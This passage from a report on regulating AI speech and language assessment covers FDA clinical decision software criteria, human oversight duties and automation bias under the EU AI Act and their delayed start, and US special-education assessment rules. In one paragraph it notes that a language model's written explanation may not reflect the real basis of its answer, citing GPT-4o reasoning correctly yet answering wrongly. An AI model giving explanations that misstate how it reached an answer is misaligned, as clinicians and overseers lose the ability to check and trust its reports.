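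The FDA makes a similar distinction in its examples. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that suggests a treatment plan for someone with diagnosed cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The FDA would regulate this software as a device if the software also analysed brain scans. The same applies to software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, which the FDA would regulate if the software produced the findings from the image. By analogy, a model that drafts a report from a clinician's scores would be less likely to be regulated as a device than one that analyses the speech recording.

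The third condition would probably exclude a program that only labels a sample "aphasia". The FDA accepts a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, but a short speech sample often has several possible explanations. A dementia app for people to use at home would not be exempt either, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

### Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation?

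The fourth condition is the most relevant to overreliance. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a tool that meets it has a clear intended use, and its methods, data sources, validation and limitations are explained in plain language. It also gives enough information about the individual patient for the clinician to review the basis of the recommendation.

Some speech tools could do this more easily than others. A model that credits a child with stating the dog's goal can quote the words "wanted to eat them", and the clinician can check the quotation and the rule. LSEAD's developers can describe how the dementia screening system works, but a clinician cannot look at the numbers it calculates from a transcript and judge whether they indicate dementia in the patient.

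A language model can always write an explanation, but the explanation may not be the real basis for its answer. In the Stanford tests, for example, GPT-4o often applied a correct rule in its reasoning and still gave a wrong answer.

The condition also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, whether or not they do it. A tool that shows the evidence for every label could meet the condition even if busy clinicians never look at that evidence. The whole test depends on intended use, so device law may not apply to a chatbot that a company offers for general purposes, even when a clinician uses it to interpret a speech sample. The main safeguard is then the professional bodies' advice, which does not specify how to check the result.

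### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

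This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to the law firm Cobalt, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed areas, including education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

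Either deadline could apply to speech analysis. A hospital program for detecting aphasia would probably have until August 2028 to comply, if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. A program that helps a school decide what kind of education a child should receive might count as an educational use of AI and have to comply by December 2027. A program that only counts morphemes may not be high-risk at all.

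Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since training did not prevent it in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Article 14 prescribes a method of checking only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and not for medical or educational assessments. At least two qualified people must generally confirm the system's match separately before anyone acts on it.

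Cobalt explains that the EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The delay leaves time to make the oversight duty more concrete. For example, the standards could require makers to plant errors in a system's output and report how many of those errors clinicians catch under normal working conditions. Makers would then have to show that oversight works, not just provide a screen and an override button.

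### Special education in American schools

In the United States, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which long predates language models, forbids public schools to use any single measure or assessment as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what educational programme the child needs. Schools must use a variety of tools and include information from the parents.

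The case of Julia, the four-year-old in the first section, shows why. Her test score and her speech sample supported different conclusions. To decide such a case under the law, a school could use a classifier's label as one piece of evidence among several, but it could not rely on the label alone, however accurate the classifier was.

The same law also requires schools to use each assessment only for purposes for which it is valid and reliable, and to choose and administer assessments so that they do not discriminate on a racial or cultural basis. Schools must assess children in the language and form most likely to give accurate information, unless that is clearly not feasible. A program that mistakes "she happy" for an error, or that nobody has tested on Spanish-speaking children, would be hard to justify under these rules. They are stricter about validity than RCSLT's principles and, unlike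 APA's draft code, already in force.

The ban on relying on a single measure is less effective if one AI system has shaped several of the measures. Suppose a speech recogniser adds word endings that a child left out. A program then calculates a normal mean length of utterance, and a language model finds few grammatical errors and drafts a reassuring summary. These three findings agree, but they all depend on the same faulty transcript. To meet the purpose of the rule, the school would need at least one piece of evidence that did not pass through the software, such as a standardised test scored by a clinician, the parents' account, or a clinician's own judgement from listening to the recording.
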